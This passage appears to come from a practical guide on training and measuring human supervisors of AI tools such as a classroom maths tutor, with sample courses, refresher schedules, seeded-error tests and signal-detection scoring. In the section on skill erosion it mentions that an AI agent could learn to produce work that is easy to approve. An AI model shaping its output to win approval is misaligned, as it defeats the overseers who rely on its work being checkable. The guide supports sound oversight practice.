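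Reviewers with stricter standards have found less evidence. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* includes only two high-quality studies of safety training. In one, Swedish telephone repair workers had fewer accidents in the two years after their training. In the other, young workers who learned to use box cutters properly had slightly fewer cuts, but the difference could have been due to chance. Hands-on training is therefore a sensible choice, but there is too little evidence for a vendor to promise that it will prevent a certain number of incidents.

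Another method, behavior modeling, has trainees watch someone do the task before they practice it. QIC-WD's *Behavior Modeling Training*, a summary of a 2005 meta-analysis by Taylor, Russ-Eft and Chan, reports large effects on people's knowledge and skill but only modest effects on what they do at work. Taylor and colleagues found that people used more of their training at work if they had seen bad examples as well as good ones, and if their managers had also received training.

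Trainers sometimes worry that people will copy the bad example. Russ-Eft and Zucchelli studied this at the training company where they worked, and report in *When Wrong is Alright* that people who see two examples tend to remember more than people who see one. A school could show its teachers a film in which someone challenges the tutor, gets an apology and moves on, and then another in which someone follows the apology with a similar question to check whether the tutor repeats the mistake.

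The finding about managers fits what happened in Poland's job centers, where some local managers discouraged counselors from overriding the profiling system. A head teacher who hasn't seen how convincing a wrong explanation looks may treat a paused class as a sign that the teacher can't cope with technology.

### Letting trainees make mistakes

In error management training, the trainer explains the basics, sets difficult tasks and encourages people to make mistakes and learn from them. Most software courses instead give trainees step-by-step instructions to prevent mistakes. *Effectiveness of Error Management Training* (Keith and Frese, 2008) combined 24 studies, with 2,183 participants in total, that compared error management training with other training. The average effect size was 0.44 in favor of error management training. It was 0.56 for performance measured after the training ended,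 and 0.80 for tasks that differed in structure from those in the training.

These figures aren't directly comparable with the averages for workplace training, because they measure how much better this method was than another course. They also include some studies in which the method did worse. In one study of electronic searching, people who followed step-by-step instructions did better by about 0.75, and in a study of decision-making, people told to avoid errors did better by 0.50. Keith and Frese argue that the method depends on feedback, because people working without a trainer beside them can learn from a mistake only if the task makes it visible.

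For an AI tutor, this suggests training teachers differently on the controls and on the judgments. Pausing a class is a short, fixed action that a teacher may have to do in a hurry, so she should practise it until she no longer has to look for the button. Working out why four pupils have the same wrong answer is different every time, so she will probably learn more by trying things and getting some of them wrong. The software shows her at once if she has paused the whole class instead of one pupil, but a trainer has to tell her if she has "corrected" an explanation that was right.

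Good performance during a course can also be misleading. Keith and Frese cite a classic experiment in which people learned three movements. Those who practiced the movements in random order did worse during training, but better on a later test, than those who practiced one movement at a time. People may learn less from a course that feels easy than from one in which they struggle, so passing should depend on a separate test at the end.

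### Preparing for surprise

Airline pilots rehearse emergencies regularly, but they usually know which one is coming, so they rarely practice recognizing them. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) gave 18 airline pilots several emergencies from their regular training, sometimes in the familiar way and sometimes unexpectedly. The pilots responded well to the familiar versions. When the same emergencies came unexpectedly, they responded more slowly and less appropriately, and their responses varied much more from one pilot to the next.

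EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, also describes how surprised pilots can abandon procedures they know well and do the first thing that comes to mind.

Dutch researchers tested a possible remedy with 20 airline pilots in a simulator. All of them practiced engine and rudder failures in a small twin-engine plane. Half knew which failure was coming and repeated the same few versions of it several times in a row. The others practiced the failures in mixed order with more variation, and had to identify each failure themselves the first time it occurred. They took longer to identify failures during practice. In a test afterward, an engine lost power and the rudder later malfunctioned. Nine of the 10 pilots with the unpredictable practice landed on the runway, compared with 2 of the 10 with the predictable practice.

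In another test, the speed indicator gave false readings, a failure neither group had practiced, and the two groups did about equally well. Unpredictable practice helped the pilots handle unexpected versions of failures they had studied, but there was no sign in this small experiment that it helped them handle surprises in general. This agrees with the Berlin findings and means that a course has to cover each important failure by name.

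Trainers can make practice unpredictable with little effort by giving each teacher the failures in a different order, starting some of them while she is busy with another pupil, and including stretches in which nothing goes wrong. If a trainer announces "now we will do the negative fractions error", the teacher practices correcting the error but not noticing it.

### The risk of teaching people to reject good output

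A course full of AI failures could make teachers too suspicious. Earlier research found that people often abandon simple algorithms after seeing even minor mistakes, and that they judge an algorithm more harshly than a human adviser who makes the same mistakes.

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten examples of an AI tool drawing diagrams from written instructions. The tool got one, three or five of the ten wrong. Participants then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The rules gave them reason to bid what they thought that chance was worth.

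| Errors in ten examples | Average bid | Value of the chance if the tool kept the same success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

The last column multiplies the success rate by the reward. It suggests that seeing errors reduced people's willingness to use the tool, but by less than the errors justified. The gap between the bid and the value was largest for the tool that was nearly always right. This may be partly because participants had to write the instructions themselves and doubted their ability, or because they disliked gambling. Still, some people may arrive at a course more wary of a good system than they should be.

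Anthis and colleagues had also expected errors on easy diagrams to put people off more than errors on hard ones, but they found no significant difference. This matters for an AI tutor, which may solve a difficult equation and then get a simple sign wrong. If teachers don't treat these errors differently on their own, the trainer has to tell them which topics each error applies to. Otherwise, a teacher who has seen three wrong answers on negative fractions may doubt the tutor's good explanations of percentages.

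Neither of the Berlin papers reports whether practice with failures made people reject correct diagnoses more often, so trainers have to measure this themselves. The tutors in Chen and colleagues' experiment resisted bad advice better than the public did, but they also rejected more of the good advice. Staged lessons should contain more correct output than faulty output, including some correct output that looks odd, and trainers should count needless interventions as mistakes.

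Trainers should also tell teachers how common each failure is in actual use, because training exercises have to include failures far more often than teachers will encounter them. The vendor's written briefing should contain the figures.

### England's AI modules for school staff

England's Department for Education offers schools free AI training materials, which it revised in May 2026. On its page *Safe use of generative AI in education* (2025), the department recommends the third module to everyone. The module consists of videos, a short task and multiple-choice questions. In the module's transcript, *The safe and effective use of AI in education* (2026), the department asks staff to adopt a "critical mindset" and warns that people who think of AI as human may trust it too much and become complacent. It also tells staff to act immediately on any child welfare concern and to speak to the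 school's safeguarding lead.

The Department for Education's *Module 2 transcript* covers errors in more detail and tells staff always to check what an AI produces. Its examples range from the absurd, such as putting glue in pizza sauce, to errors a busy teacher could overlook, such as lesson ideas based on the discredited theory of learning styles. One contributor describes complacency as the danger that a tool does a good job often enough for people to stop checking it.

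This is sound advice, but it closely resembles what the Berlin students who were only warned received. Staff hear about errors but don't have to find any in a working tutor while thirty pupils need their attention. Burke's classification puts videos among the least engaging methods, although the task and the questions make this training more engaging than video alone.

The department designed the modules mainly for staff who use AI in their own work, and for general safety, so it would be a mistake for a school to treat them as a course in supervision. The Chartered College of Teaching's *Safe and Effective Use of AI in Education* page adds a free certified assessment. A certificate is useful evidence of what a teacher knows, but it doesn't show that she would notice a wrong explanation during a lesson. A school could ask teachers to complete the modules before its own training sessions and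 use those sessions for practice.

### A sample half-day course for teachers

This example course, which nobody has tested, is for 12 teachers who will supervise the fictional AI tutor from the sample briefing. The vendor supplies a practice version of the tutor with eight scripted pupils, and the trainer hands out photocopied pages from the pupils' exercise books. The head teacher takes the course with everyone else.

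| Time | Activity | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Beforehand | Teachers read the vendor's one-page briefing and complete the department's modules. | This leaves the morning free for practice. |
| 9:00 | First practice lesson. The tutor makes two mistakes, and no alert appears. The trainer does not say what to look for. | Many teachers will miss at least one mistake, and no pupil suffers. |
| 9:15 | The trainer replays the lesson and shows each teacher what she caught and missed. | The tutor itself gives no sign that a teacher has missed something. |
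| 9:35 | Teachers watch two short films, one of a colleague who handles a failure well and one of a colleague who handles it badly. Each teacher then writes down a failure that could happen in her own class. | People use more of their training when they have seen both kinds of example. |
| 10:00 | Teachers explore the controls and make mistakes with them. They then pause and restart one pupil and the whole class until they can do it without searching. Each teacher also sends a report and calls the helpline once. | A teacher who has already used a control is less likely to hesitate. |
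| 10:30 | Break | |
| 10:45 | Two more practice lessons of 15 minutes, each followed by 10 minutes of feedback. Every teacher gets the failures in a different order, and in some stretches nothing goes wrong. | Teachers practice recognizing failures as well as responding to them. |
| 11:35 | Test lesson, without help | Performance during practice is a poor guide to what people have learned. |
| 12:05 | Teachers see their results and repeat whatever they missed. The head teacher explains what will happen when someone pauses a class. | Staff need to hear from her that they may use the controls. |
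| 12:30 | End | |

The practice lessons draw on these situations:

| What the teacher meets | What she should do |
|---|---|
| The tutor gets a sign wrong in a negative fraction. No alert appears, but the wrong line is in the pupil's exercise book. | Correct the line on the board, and check two more books. |
| The screen recommends moving a pupil to the next topic, but most of his written answers are wrong. | Overrule the recommendation. |
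| The tutor keeps questioning a pupil who already has the answer. | Press "Next topic". |
| The teacher challenges a wrong explanation. The tutor apologizes and gives another wrong one. | Pause that pupil's chat and explain the step herself. |
| The tutor uses an unusual method that is correct and that the class has met. | Leave it alone. |
| While the teacher is helping someone else, an alert shows that a pupil has written that he is afraid to go home. | Go to the child-protection lead at once. |

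The trainer should tell teachers in advance that the morning includes an invented message about a child's welfare, without saying when it will appear. The trainer should also let any teacher practice that part privately if they prefer.

The test lesson lasts 30 minutes and contains 20 outputs for the teacher to judge. Eight are faulty. In four of these the tutor makes a mistake without any alert, and in the other four the screen recommends something wrong. The remaining 12 are sound, though three of them look strange. The lesson also includes one welfare message. To pass, a teacher must:

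- deal correctly with at least seven of the eight faults;
- step in needlessly on no more than two of the 12 sound outputs;
- pause one pupil, and later the whole class, within ten seconds of deciding to;
- take the welfare message to the right person.

A teacher can miss only one fault and still pass, so she can't pass by noticing silent mistakes while accepting whatever the screen recommends. She also can't pass by correcting everything, because needless interventions are limited.

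Eight faults are too few to measure a teacher's skill precisely. A teacher who would catch 95% of such faults in the long run has about a 94% chance of getting at least seven right, and one who would catch 60% has about an 11% chance. The test is precise enough to find teachers who need more practice, but not to rank staff. It also contains far more faults than an ordinary lesson, so passing shows that a teacher can recognize these failures when she is alert, which is easier than noticing one after weeks without a failure.

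A teacher who fails the test can practice again on the faults she missed and take a new version the following week. Until she passes, a colleague who has passed should be in the room when her class uses the tutor. If most of the group still miss the same fault after practice, the school should ask the vendor to fix or block it instead of relying on teachers to catch it.

The course takes 42 hours of teachers' time, plus the trainer's. It can be this short only because the teachers already know the mathematics and their pupils, so they only need to learn the tutor's weak spots and controls. A school whose vendor has no practice version can use printed chats and have colleagues play the pupils, but staff still need to practice with the real buttons. When an update changes the tutor's weak spots, the trainer has to replace the staged failures, or teachers will learn to look for mistakes the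 tutor no longer makes.

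## Keeping attention and skill after the first weeks

A teacher who passed the test in September may be a worse supervisor by spring, partly because the AI tutor has improved. Suppose she opens ten chats a day and notices every mistake. If one chat in 20 contains a mistake, she finds one about every other day. If the vendor fixes most of the faults and only one chat in 200 contains a mistake, she finds one about every 20 school days. Her checking turns up nothing on the other 19 days, and she gets a tenth as much practice at correcting the tutor.

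The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that the more a system can do, the less prepared its operator is for its failures. She called this an irony of automation.

### Attention when nothing goes wrong

*Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) reviews experiments on people who watch reliable machines. In one, people in a simple flight simulator had to notice engine faults. They noticed over 70% when they monitored by hand. When automation did the monitoring and they had two other tasks, they noticed far fewer of the automation's failures. This drop did not occur when they had no other tasks.

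In another experiment, pilots in a simulator thought about unrelated things more often when the automation left them nothing to do, although they could have used the time to plan the rest of the flight.

A school may therefore get more from a teacher spending ten minutes only checking chats than from her monitoring them for a whole lesson while teaching. She still has to respond to alerts during the lesson. These checks should be short, because Gouraud and colleagues also cite research suggesting that nobody can sustain this kind of attention efficiently for hours.

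### Rare failures are easier to miss

People also miss rare things more often than common ones. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005 with simulated baggage screening. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Professionals have the same weakness. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of it in trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers, who overlook road hazards more often when hazards are rare. One reason may be that people get used to answering "nothing there" and do so too quickly. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people and concluded that the main cause was wandering attention.

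A better system can do less harm even if supervisors miss a larger share of its failures, because it fails less often. At Wolfe's rates, people who look through 1,000 images miss 35 targets when 500 of the images contain one, but only 3 when 10 do. A safety plan is dangerous if it assumes that supervisors will still catch 93% of failures once failures are rare.

Researchers have struggled to find a way to keep people from missing rare targets. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including making people slow down and having two people search together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that the only one that helped was adding short bursts in which targets were common and people got feedback. These bursts also led to more false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, slipping test images in among the real ones worked no better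 than having two people screen each image. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, rewards reduced the tendency to miss rare targets.

These experiments used pictures, so the exact rates won't apply to reading chats. A refresher course could still work like one of Wolfe's bursts, if the trainer also watches for needless interventions afterwards.

Some failures are too rare for any refresher to help much. Radiologists who screen for breast cancer look for three or four cases in every 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. The child-protection cases that a school's detector misses are even rarer. When a failure becomes that rare, the deployer should take it off the supervisor's list if it does little harm, and pay for better automatic detection if it is serious.

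### Eight tutors over three months

Most experiments on attention last an hour or two, but supervisors work for months. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Cedric Faas and colleagues followed eight tutors on a university statistics course through a three-month teaching period. Besides teaching and grading, each tutor had to review at least five conversations a week between students and an AI learning assistant, and comment on how the assistant should have behaved. The assistant served 159 students, whose names the tutors could not see. The researchers sat in on the tutors' weekly meetings, ran workshops after six and 12 weeks, and gave out four questionnaires.

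The tutors found the workload manageable and had plenty of freedom in how they did it, but they disliked the task. They called it "boring" and "tedious" because the chats were so alike. Several felt cut off from the students, although helping students was what they valued about tutoring. Seven of the eight said in the first workshop that they couldn't tell whether their comments had any effect. Over the weeks, they brought up the task less and less in their meetings.

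In week 9, the researchers made six changes.

| Change | What it did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | Tutors chose which chats to review, for example by length. | Seven tutors valued the control, but the task was still repetitive. |
| Peer sharing | Tutors posted chats with a comment for the others to see. | It created "a sense of community", but in the questionnaire all but one tutor rated the task as no more sociable than before, or less. |
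| Feedback inbox | Tutors received comments on their own reviews. | They liked it but wanted comments more often. |
| Save for later | Tutors marked chats to return to. | They had little need for it, though one used it to discuss hard cases with colleagues. |
| Student messages | Tutors wrote to a student about a mistake or misunderstanding. | Their interventions felt more direct, but students couldn't reply, so it did little for contact. |
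| One change to the assistant | The researchers rewrote its instructions, using the tutors' comments. | Tutors saw more point in the task and wanted such changes to continue. |

After the changes, seven of the eight tutors gave higher ratings for mastery, which covered clear goals and feedback on their performance. But in the second workshop, all eight were still unsure what effect their comments had.

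Their doubts were partly justified. The tutors' comments changed nothing for two months because the lecturer wanted to check their quality before letting them affect what students saw. The comments altered the assistant only once, in week 9, when it was instructed to explain context briefly and give away less in its hints. The lecturer's caution was reasonable, but a better screen can't show people the effect of comments that aren't being used. A deployer that needs a trial period should tell supervisors when it will start to use their reports.

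The tutors also lacked a shared standard. One realized that something had looked like a problem in one chat and the opposite in another. Faas and colleagues argue that software can expose such disagreements, but that the teaching team, the deployer or the vendor has to decide how the assistant should behave.

They also warn about tutors learning from the chats, which several tutors enjoyed. A tutor who gets her idea of a good answer from the assistant becomes less able to judge its answers independently.

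The study followed only eight tutors, who used the new features for about three weeks near the end of the course, when their other work was getting heavier. It examined how they experienced the work, not how many faults they caught, so it can't show whether more satisfying work makes people better supervisors.

### How habits change with experience

Far more data exist on people who use coding agents, which write and run software for them. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes Anthropic's study of its own agent, Claude Code, which by default required people to approve each action. New users turned off approval for the entire session in about 20% of their sessions, while people who had used the agent for around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its work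 steps compared with 5% for new users.

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) adds that some people may simply be adjusting the settings to their preferences as they get to know the product.

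Requiring people to approve every action gave little protection in a later experiment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes 1,053 paid testers who each received one plainly dangerous command among the usual requests for permission. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. They were working in a test environment, where mistakes had no consequences for them, and Anthropic published the result to support replacing most of these requests with an automated check. Even so, the share of dangerous commands that testers stopped fell steeply within a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

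In ordinary use, people approved 97% of requests for single actions but rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them. This suggests that supervisors think harder about a few large decisions than about many small ones. It doesn't prove that people were careless in approving single actions, since most of those are probably harmless.

These figures are weaker evidence about teachers or shop managers. Most people who use a coding agent chose it, and they can often see whether their program runs, whereas a benefits official didn't choose the risk score she works with and may never learn that it was wrong. People who dislike an agent are also unlikely to reach 750 sessions with it. The interruption rates don't show whether people interrupted at the right moments or what they missed.

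Knowledge of the task mattered more than a coding background in Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), for which an AI model read about 400,000 sessions and rated how well each person knew the task. In sessions that produced code, software professionals reached a verified success 34% of the time, modestly more than the 29% for everyone else. When a session ran into trouble, novices at the task gave up without producing any code in 19% of cases, compared with 5% to 7% for people who knew the task better.

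That is encouraging for supervisors who know the subject, such as mathematics teachers. But these people were finishing their own work, and Anthropic didn't measure whether they noticed the agent's mistakes.

### Does supervising erode skill?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI agents damages the abilities that oversight needs. People who review an agent's work do less of the work themselves, so they look for evidence and weigh alternatives less often. Their skill fades, they lose track of what the agent is doing, and they approve its work more readily. Mitchell and colleagues also raise the possibility that the agent will learn to produce work that is easy to approve, if the vendor treats those approvals as a sign of success when training the next version.

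Decades of research on automation support the earlier steps, including the work that Gouraud and colleagues review, but the evidence from current AI is thinner. Mitchell and colleagues cite software developers who felt distant from the code they had to check, research on students who rely on AI chat systems, and early signs of weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. Essay writing differs from supervision, and none of this evidence shows how much skill a supervisor loses or how fast.

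Checking may lapse before other skills do. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) classifies scenarios of what could go wrong with AI agents at work, and in 1,420 of them (17%) workers stop questioning or checking what the agent produces. The scenarios are hypothetical, so the percentage doesn't show how often this happens.

Critics might reply that people will adapt, as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions the person has to follow as they happen. Anthropic's data partly support both sides. Experienced users interrupt more, which looks like adaptation, but the testers got worse as they saw more requests.

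Mitchell and colleagues propose many remedies, which they haven't tested as a package. The list below gives the main ones that earlier sections haven't covered, with examples for the supervisors in this reference.

| Remedy | Example | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Answer a question before approving | The software asks the benefits official what evidence would change her mind. | Research on prompts that make people reflect while they search with AI |
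| Look for hasty approval | The platform notices that a moderator's reviews are getting shorter while he approves as much as ever. | Research on AI advice under time pressure |
| Look for fewer questions | The office checks whether officials still ask for more information when the stakes rise. | None yet. This is a new proposal. |
| Work without the AI | The floor manager writes one schedule a month by hand. | Research on skills lost through automation |
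| Take breaks and rotate | Two moderators swap between reviewing the filter's decisions and answering members. | Research on fatigue and on long periods of monitoring |
| Separate the roles | The person who judges the tutor's quality isn't the one who gets credit for its use. | The argument by Sterz and colleagues that supervisors need fitting intentions |

The list also includes having people decide before they see the AI's output, and seeded errors, which are known faults planted among real outputs. Breaks, rotation and separate roles still work when a supervisor's judgment is slipping, because they don't depend on her noticing it. Tracking how people review is riskier, because it is a form of workplace surveillance and a manager could use the data to rate staff. A deployer that tracks reviews should agree with staff beforehand on how it will use the data.

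New staff need more because, unlike the child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, they may never acquire the skill. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes that software deliberately give junior staff tasks at the edge of their ability and gradually withdraw the AI's help. A benefits office could start more simply by having new officials decide their first hundred claims without a score.

### How soon unused skills fade

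*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, describes skill lost through disuse as, in principle, the simplest kind of skill loss to repair, because the remedy is to restore the missing practice. It is harder to decide how often people should practice.

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Winfred Arthur and colleagues, 1998) combined the results of 53 articles. People lost almost no skill on the day they were trained, but after more than a year without practice their performance fell by about 1.4 standard deviations. Mental skills tended to fade more than physical ones, so a teacher will probably forget how to spot a wrong explanation sooner than how to press "Pause class".

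The analysis doesn't give an ideal interval for refreshers, and it concerns skills that people stopped using altogether. A teacher who corrects the AI tutor every week is already practicing that skill. But she may go all year without stopping the tutor for the whole class or handling a message about abuse, so refreshers should always include both tasks.

### A sample twelve-month schedule

This schedule, which nobody has tested, is for the fictional school whose 12 teachers took the half-day course.

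| When | What happens | Time for each teacher |
|---|---|---|
| September, before the tutor starts | Half-day course and test | 3.5 hours |
| Every week | Each class has one mathematics lesson without the tutor, and the teacher checks the work herself. | None extra |
| Every week, in rotation | One teacher reads 30 random chats that raised no alert, in two half-hour sittings. The duty then passes to a colleague. | About 3 hours a year |
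| Every month from September to June | In a ten-minute meeting, teachers hear what became of their reports and settle one case on which they disagreed. | 1 hour 40 minutes a year |
| October, January and May | Refresher: a practice lesson with frequent faults and feedback, a full stop, and a message about a child's welfare | 30 minutes each time |
| Before the first lesson after an update that changes the briefing | Practice on the new weak spots. If the vendor has replaced the underlying model, teachers retake the test. | 15 minutes, or 30 with the test |
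| June | Teachers and the head teacher decide which failures to drop from the list and which to add. | 30 minutes |
| August, before the new school year | Teachers retake the test, because they haven't used the tutor all summer. | 30 minutes |

This adds up to about 11 hours per teacher in the first year, plus the time for updates. The first refresher comes early so that the trainer can correct bad habits before they settle. If nearly everyone does well at the January refresher, the school can drop the one in May. If many teachers miss the same fault, the school should hold the next refresher within a month.

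The monthly news about reports should include the ones that led to nothing, as in this example.

| What a teacher reported | What happened |
|---|---|
| The tutor gave wrong signs in three ratio questions. | The vendor confirmed the fault and fixed it on November 14. You no longer need to check for it. |
| The hints are too long for slow readers. | The vendor will not change this before summer. Until then, choose "Short hints" under "Class settings". |
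| The tutor used a strange method for percentages. | The method was correct. Thank you for asking, and please keep reporting methods you don't recognize. |

A forum with only one moderator can't rotate the work, but its moderator could trade an hour of reviewing each week with the moderator of another forum that uses the same filter. Each would then see unfamiliar posts and have a colleague to ask about the difficult ones.

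## Measuring whether supervisors catch failures

To find out whether its teachers catch an AI tutor's mistakes, a school has to know which outputs were wrong and compare them with what the teachers did. Holding every scheduled training session doesn't provide this information. Most deployers have only a log of how often staff overruled the system.

### Why the override rate misleads

Suppose two benefits officials, Maria and Paul, each review the same 1,000 risk scores, 20 of which are wrong. Maria is behind on her work, so she overrules 20 scores at random to look careful. Paul reads the files and also overrules 20.

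| | Maria | Paul |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong scores caught | 0.4 on average | 15 |
| Wrong scores missed | 19.6 on average | 5 |
| Sound scores overruled | 19.6 on average | 5 |

Changes in the override rate are just as hard to interpret. If Paul's rate halves, the vendor may have fixed half the faults, or Paul may have stopped reading half the files. A sudden change is worth investigating, but a target for overrides would encourage more people to work like Maria. For the same reason, the share of drafts that tutors edited in the LearnLM trial can't show how many errors they missed.

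Asking supervisors how well they are doing doesn't help much either. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people wrote short programs with an AI coding agent. In some tasks, the researchers planted a defect that the supplied tests didn't catch. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks. In 34 of the other 43 (79%), they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

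### Telling bad from good, and being ready to act

Psychologists use signal detection theory to study how people pick out a signal from noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who look for inaccurate and unfair AI outputs. The theory separates two things that an override rate combines: how well a supervisor can tell bad outputs from good ones (sensitivity) and how readily she intervenes when she isn't sure (response bias).

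Suppose a forum moderator reviews 440 of the filter's decisions. The platform has planted 40 wrong ones and confirmed that the other 400 are sound. He overrules 30 of the wrong decisions and 20 of the sound ones.

- Hit rate = 30 ÷ 40 = 75%
- False-alarm rate = 20 ÷ 400 = 5%

The next step is to convert each rate to a z-score, the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left. The spreadsheet function NORM.S.INV does this. The z-score is 0.67 for 75% and −1.64 for 5%.

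- Sensitivity (d′) = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate) = 0.67 + 1.64 ≈ 2.3
- Criterion (c) = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] = −½ × (0.67 − 1.64) ≈ 0.5

A d′ of zero means someone is guessing, as Maria was. A criterion of zero is neutral, and a positive one means the moderator wants fairly strong evidence before he overrules the filter. The formulas don't work if a rate is exactly 0% or 100%. The usual remedy is to add 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms, and 1 to the total each is divided by.

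The platform would need different remedies to improve the two numbers. If the moderator became neutral but no better at telling bad decisions from good, he would catch about 35 of the 40 errors and overrule about 49 of the 400 sound decisions. The platform might want that if missed abuse does much more harm than a wrongly restored or removed post. It can probably make him neutral by changing its instructions or penalties. To catch more errors without overruling more sound decisions, he needs better information, more time or more practice.

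The test also makes the moderator look more efficient than he would be in ordinary use, because one in 11 of the test decisions was wrong. If only 20 in 1,000 were wrong, he would catch 15 errors and overrule 49 sound decisions at the same rates. Paul also caught 15 errors but overruled only 5 sound scores, which gives him a d′ of about 3.2. The moderator would probably also miss a larger share of errors when they are rare, as most people do.

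With 40 planted errors, the 95% interval for his hit rate runs from about 60% to 86%. If he scores 85% next time, he may have improved or just been lucky. The choice of errors can matter even more than luck. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, the share of participants who fixed the planted defect ranged from 8% in one task to 75% in another. To compare this year's results with last year's, a platform should therefore keep the same mix of easy and hard errors.

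### Fictional threats at airport security

Many airports test baggage screeners on the job with threat image projection, software that adds a recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. The screener presses a button if she suspects a threat. Hofer and Schwaninger explain in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* that a message then tells her whether she found a projected image, missed one, or raised an alarm when none was projected. If there was a projected image, she examines the bag again without it. If she raised an alarm and there was no projected image, staff inspect the bag further.

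The best evidence that these tests measure real detection ability comes from *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues. They analyzed about 1.2 million projected images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, along with the results of 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through in their bags. Screeners who found more of the projected images were more likely to find the real items. But screeners found a smaller share of the real items than of the projected images, so one who finds 90% of projected images will probably catch fewer than 90% of real threats.

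Scoring individuals takes a lot of data. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 projected images per screener were enough for a rough comparison, as long as the images weren't too easy. If a score has consequences, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend a higher standard, which took 214 images on average. The screeners saw about 345 every six months. A teacher who got one seeded error a week, 38 weeks a year, would need more than two and a half years to reach 100. The exact number would differ for teachers, but a school should judge its staff as a group.

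It is less clear that projected images make screeners better at their work. Scores rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or had just got used to the images. The airport also had no usable record of false alarms, so some of the rise could have come from screeners pressing the button more readily. Screeners who only see fictional threats may also assume that a bag is safe once the software shows that it contains no projected image.

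Some of the images also look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger had 51 screeners rate 600 images. About a third had a visible flaw or showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun on top of a small purse. This may not distort the scores much. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), the same researchers tested 83 other screeners and report that they more easily found threats at odd angles to the other items. They estimate that without this flaw, screeners would have missed 12.8% of projected threats instead of 11.7%.

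### Seeding errors without harming anyone

An X-ray screener can hold a bag for a second look, but an error planted in an AI tutor's output could reach a pupil within seconds. The deployer therefore has to make sure that a planted error can't affect a real person, even if the supervisor misses it. The simplest way is to attach the error to a fictitious person.

| Supervisor | Seeded error | Why it does no harm |
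|---|---|---|
| Teacher | A wrong explanation in an invented pupil's chat, placed among the finished chats she reviews | No real pupil sees it. |
| Moderator | A copy of an old post, with the names changed and the wrong decision attached | Only he can see the copy, and the original stays as it was. |
| Floor manager | A theft alert about a colleague who has agreed to play a customer | No real customer is involved. |
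| Benefits official | A copy of a closed claim, with a new name and a wrong score | The software can't pay, refuse or write to anyone about the claim. |

The software should reveal the seeded error as soon as the supervisor has acted or run out of time. It should keep seeded cases out of the deployer's statistics and the vendor's training data. Someone should test the whole process once before staff encounter it, to confirm that no seeded cases leak out. The deployer should seed only a few errors, because an official who spends twenty minutes on an invented claim keeps a real claimant waiting.

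A school should not plant an unannounced message about abuse or self-harm, since a teacher might call the police or a parent. Staff can practice responding to such messages more safely in refresher sessions, where they know one may come.

Real mistakes from past reports make the best seeded errors because they look like what supervisors will meet. The set should cover a range of difficulty and, like the practice lessons, include some sound outputs that look odd. Buser and colleagues advise replacing the easiest images when the average score nears 90%. A deployer that plants an error just after a real breakdown may overestimate how often supervisors catch failures. In the coding study, participants fixed 12 of 24 planted defects that came right after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between, though the groups were tiny.

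Staff should know that some errors are planted and how the deployer will use the results, but not which outputs are fake. The results will probably still overstate how well staff catch real failures, because, as *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) warns, people behave differently when they suspect a test. The paper proposes that AI companies measure how many planted flaws get past both their automated monitors and their human reviewers, and notes that US clinical laboratories already have to process samples with known but undisclosed results. In its *Human review* guidance, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), suggests a version of this method for AI decisions called "mystery shopping", in which reviewers receive deliberately misleading information.

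Suppose one of a school's 12 teachers reads 30 chats each week, and the school adds two invented chats, each with one error. Over a year, that is 76 seeded errors, or about six per teacher. If the teachers catch 57, their combined hit rate is 75%, with an interval from about 64% to 83%. This tests how well they read finished chats. The school still needs practice lessons to find out whether they notice mistakes during a lesson.

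### Auditing what supervisors approved

Seeded errors test only for failures that somebody thought of. To find others, a second person has to recheck a random sample of outputs that supervisors approved. An auditor who rechecked 100 scores that Maria approved would find two wrong ones on average, but if she rechecked 100 of Paul's, she would find a wrong one only about half the time.

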